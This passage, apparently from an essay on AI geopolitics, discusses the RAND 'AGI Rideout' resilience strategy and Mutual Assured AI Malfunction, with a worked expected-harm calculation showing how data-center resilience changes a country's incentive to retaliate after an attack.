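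In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down, and is modeled on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's proposal also centers on resilience, including dispersed and hardened sites, and relies on a guaranteed ability to retaliate.

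Resilience reduces the harm done by a false promise to stop, though it does not make the promise more believable. Suppose a country that lost a data center would suffer 40 units of harm if it retaliated at once, whatever the attacker had planned. If it waits, it suffers no further harm if the attacker stops and 100 units if the attacker continues. With a 50 percent chance of a stop, the expected harm from waiting is 50 units, so the country does better to retaliate. If resilience reduces the harm from further strikes to 60 units, the expected harm from waiting falls to 30, and the country does better to wait. The chance of a stop above which waiting is better drops from 60 percent to 33 percent. China would still do better to retaliate if it put the chance of an American stop at 19 percent, because its expected harm from waiting would be about 49 units.

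Mutual Assured AI Malfunction calls for the opposite of resilience, because it depends on each country's data centers remaining open to sabotage. One advantage of resilience is that either country can adopt it alone, without believing anything the other says. Its costs fall largely on private companies, and Mueller expects them to resist sacrificing efficiency for a danger they do not take seriously. Resilience also protects every project equally, so if a government feared superintelligence regardless of who built it, the project it most wanted to stop would be harder to reach and require a larger attack.
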